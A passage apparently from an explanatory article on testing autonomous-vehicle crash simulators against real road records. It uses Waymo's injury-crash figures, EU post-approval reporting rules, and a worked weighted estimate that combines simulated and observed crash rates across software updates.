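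The road record also doesn't show that Waymo's simulated crash rates were accurate. Suppose the fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. The fleet is much safer than people whether the simulator predicted 0.35 or 1.4. A prediction of 0.35 would have missed half the risk, while 1.4 would have exaggerated it and might have led the company to delay a useful service.

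To test its simulator, a company would have to publish a prediction before the driving took place, naming the software version, the roads and the type of crash, and giving a range. In its September announcement, Waymo instead compared its fleet with human drivers.

The 2020 paper by Schwall and colleagues comes closer, but its simulations covered drives that had already taken place. Its count of mostly minor contacts can't be checked against later injury crashes, which happened with different software and in more cities.

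A simulator's predictions of injury crashes could now be properly tested against road records. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter. At its average rate so far, it would have about 34 injury crashes per quarter. If the simulator had predicted 17 and that prediction were correct, the chance of 34 or more crashes would be only about one in 5,000, so a single quarter would be enough to reveal an error of that size.

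At the EU's indicative rate and 50 kilometres per hour, only 0.16 deaths would be expected in a quarter. If a simulator's estimate of the death rate were wrong by a factor of two, the error would usually not show in road records for years.

### Correcting a simulator after launch

EU rules require manufacturers to keep checking their vehicles after approval. They must report a collision without delay if it injures someone badly enough to need medical help, causes damage above a certain threshold or sets off an airbag. They have a month to report certain other problems, including driving outside the conditions the vehicle was designed for, even without a collision. Every year they must show that their vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before launch. If that assessment included a simulated crash rate, the yearly report could be used to test that rate, although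 the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to publish either the simulated rate or the one recorded on the road.

A developer can improve a simulator by re-running road events in it with the same software and starting conditions. If a real car hit a cyclist but the simulated car stops in time, the developer checks where the two drives first differ. The real sensors may have detected the cyclist later, or the real brakes may have taken longer to act. The developer then needs to test the corrected simulator on other events, just as a driving policy needs to be tested on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

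The developer should do the same with uneventful drives, because a simulator that learned only from crashes could produce too many of them. It also helps to compare how often hazards occur on real roads and in simulation. If real cars meet closed lanes five times as often as simulated cars do, the developer can give those scenarios five times the weight without changing how the simulator works.

Road data can also correct the estimated crash rate directly. Suppose simulation predicts s = 1 crash per million kilometres, and the developer trusts this as much as b = 4 million kilometres of real driving. The fleet then has x = 12 crashes in n = 6 million kilometres. A weighted estimate is

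(sb + x) / (b + n) = (4 + 12) / (4 + 6) = 1.6 crashes per million kilometres

The estimate lies between the simulated rate of 1 and the observed rate of 2. The further the fleet drives, the less the simulated rate affects the estimate.

A software release makes part of this record out of date. If the developer thinks that the old driving is only half as informative about the new version, both x and n lose half their weight:

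(4 + 6) / (4 + 3) = 1.4 crashes per million kilometres

The estimated crash rate has fallen, but there is no evidence that the new version is safer. Giving the old record less weight moved the estimate back towards the simulator's prediction, which was too low. The developer should therefore correct the simulator before using it to judge the new release.

How much of a car's earlier road record still applies after a software update depends on what the update changed. An update to how a car parks should have little effect on its behaviour at junctions, so most of the evidence about junctions still applies. A new perception network could change how the car responds to almost everything. Even a narrow fix needs new evidence about the fault it was meant to correct, as Waymo found when its cars entered closed freeway lanes again three days after an update.

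Combining all software versions in one total can hide a dangerous release. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes doubled for a quarter, the reduction over its history would fall only from 82% to about 79%. The change would be obvious in that quarter's own figures, with about 68 crashes instead of 34. EU rules help investigators separate the versions by requiring a vehicle to record which software it was running at the time of each collision or emergency manoeuvre.
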